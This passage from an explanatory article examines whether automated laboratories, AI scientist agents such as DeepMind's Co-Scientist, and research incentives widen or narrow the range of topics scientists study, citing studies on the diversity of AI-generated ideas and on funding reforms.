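The figure for the Genesis Mission comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *Science*, a news aggregator that credits Bloomberg. Britain has also issued a call for ideas on automated laboratories, and it already has the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory. Google DeepMind pays independent scientists to test hypotheses they developed with its AI agents. The company is also investing in automated laboratories, so it has an interest in the case for them.

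The DREAM Cloud Lab, which received its grant in July 2026, combines a laboratory with a dataset. Scientists anywhere can request a protein that does a particular job, and the results go back to the AI model to improve its next design. The laboratory plans to make and characterise more than 300,000 proteins in four years. If the grant covered all the costs, each protein would cost about $67, compared with $100,000 or more to determine one structure by traditional methods. The tasks differ, but the gap suggests that some kinds of data could become much cheaper. However, proteins are already among the subjects with the most data.

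Automation could add to the crowding. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that laboratories can still automate only a limited range of experiments, "mostly some chemistry experiments", and that work with animals is much harder to automate. If robots in the invented laboratory cut a familiar test from a week to a day while an unfamiliar one still took five weeks, the unfamiliar idea would look even less attractive. Better equipment won't remove every delay, because cells need time to grow.

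Budgets, protein counts and project totals do not show whether any of these programmes has widened the range of topics. Most of the programmes are too new for a fair test, but funders could plan one now. When more teams qualify than a laboratory can take, the laboratory could choose among them by lottery and later compare the topics that winners and losers went on to study.

### Agents that choose their own questions

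Yong Li told Zhao that future AI systems should become autonomous agents capable of scientific creativity, which could widen the range of research again.

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, a 2026 paper in favor of developing AI scientists, argues that they could widen research on problems with far more possible answers than people could examine. Examples include families of theories of gravity and combinations of interacting genes. AI agents could generate many candidate answers, compare them with existing data and propose experiments to tell the best ones apart.

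Google DeepMind gives two examples of what its Co-Scientist agent can do. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Before they published the answer, Penadés described the problem to the agent, and two days later the same answer was at the top of its list of five. In the second example, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two, and Co-Scientist suggested three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of his worked, but two of the agent's did.

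Both cases show that an agent can find good answers to questions supplied by scientists. In the first, the agent reached the same idea a human team already had, which is impressive as a test of reasoning but is not evidence that agents widen the range of ideas.

Studies disagree on whether AI-generated research ideas are less varied than human ones. Tang and Yang found that agents' ideas were more concentrated than human research, while *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* found that reasoning models' hypotheses were as varied as those written by humans. The same study found that language models rating hypotheses for novelty strongly favoured those written by language models, which is a problem for agents that judge their own originality. Widely used automatic measures of novelty also agreed only weakly with experts. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue any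 AI-generated hypothesis, however good they thought it was, so even a very original agent might have little influence on what laboratories study.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that cautious agents can drift towards what is already known, while agents tuned for originality are more likely to go wrong. Evans told Brown that developers will have to build curiosity, different perspectives and disagreement into agents, or the agents will concentrate on the same benchmarks as people who use AI.

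He and Xu publicly tested two agents at a conference in Beijing in November 2025. They had built the agents with OmniScientist, a framework meant to let agents collaborate and follow scientific norms. *OmniScientist* (2025) gives its aim as expanding the boundaries of human knowledge. The agents joined two Nobel laureates on a panel and struggled to keep up with the conversation. "It did not go as well as I would want it to," Xu told Brown. A panel discussion tests conversation more than creativity, so the result is weak evidence about whether Li's proposal could work.

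### Changing what scientists gain

Better tools may not change what scientists choose to study if the rewards stay the same. "Individual scientists have a shared problem, which is survival," Evans told Riddle. Because of the public goods problem he describes, they have little reason to take up neglected questions.

In the invented laboratory, changing the rewards would do more to widen the range of research than adding a second set of equipment. If success with an unfamiliar idea earned more than five times as much credit as success with a familiar one, the laboratory would go back to testing two unfamiliar ideas and four familiar ones in its original 14 weeks.

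At present, reviewers may be narrowing the range of research. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a 2016 experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, who randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals received lower scores. Random assignment makes it unlikely that those proposals got harsher reviewers, but some of them may have been weaker.

Evans would direct more money to data collection and to areas where AI is not yet much help. He told Brown it would be "tragic" to exclude scientists who don't use AI, because they work on a wider set of problems. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* recommends that institutions stop rewarding speed and paper counts, that funders ask applicants for an AI-use plan, and that journals require authors to state what AI did at each stage of the research. Anyone repeating the *Nature* study could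 then use those statements instead of inferring AI use from abstracts.

Many current incentives encourage researchers to use more AI. Aiken cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier, though only 27% felt adequately trained. *Translating AI into scientific impact* warns that rewarding everyone for adopting AI may lead scientists to add it for show. It suggests that funders support institutions with different strengths instead of expecting them all to follow the same template.

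If only one university stops counting papers, its scientists may be at a disadvantage when they apply for grants or jobs elsewhere. Large funders are better placed to act, but they have trouble judging applications because AI has made good writing a less reliable sign of a good project. Some reformers would rely more on an applicant's track record, but that could steer even more money to AI adopters, who have more papers and citations. Britain's Medical Research Council has instead brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants.

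In *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, published in Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell warns that many proposed remedies for waste in science do more harm than the waste itself. He argues that when someone finds a reliable way through peer review, others copy it until it becomes a genre. Rewarding unusual topics could create another genre, with scientists choosing subjects because they are odd. A funder's target for knowledge extent would be especially easy to meet, because one very strange project could raise the score while every other project stayed the same.
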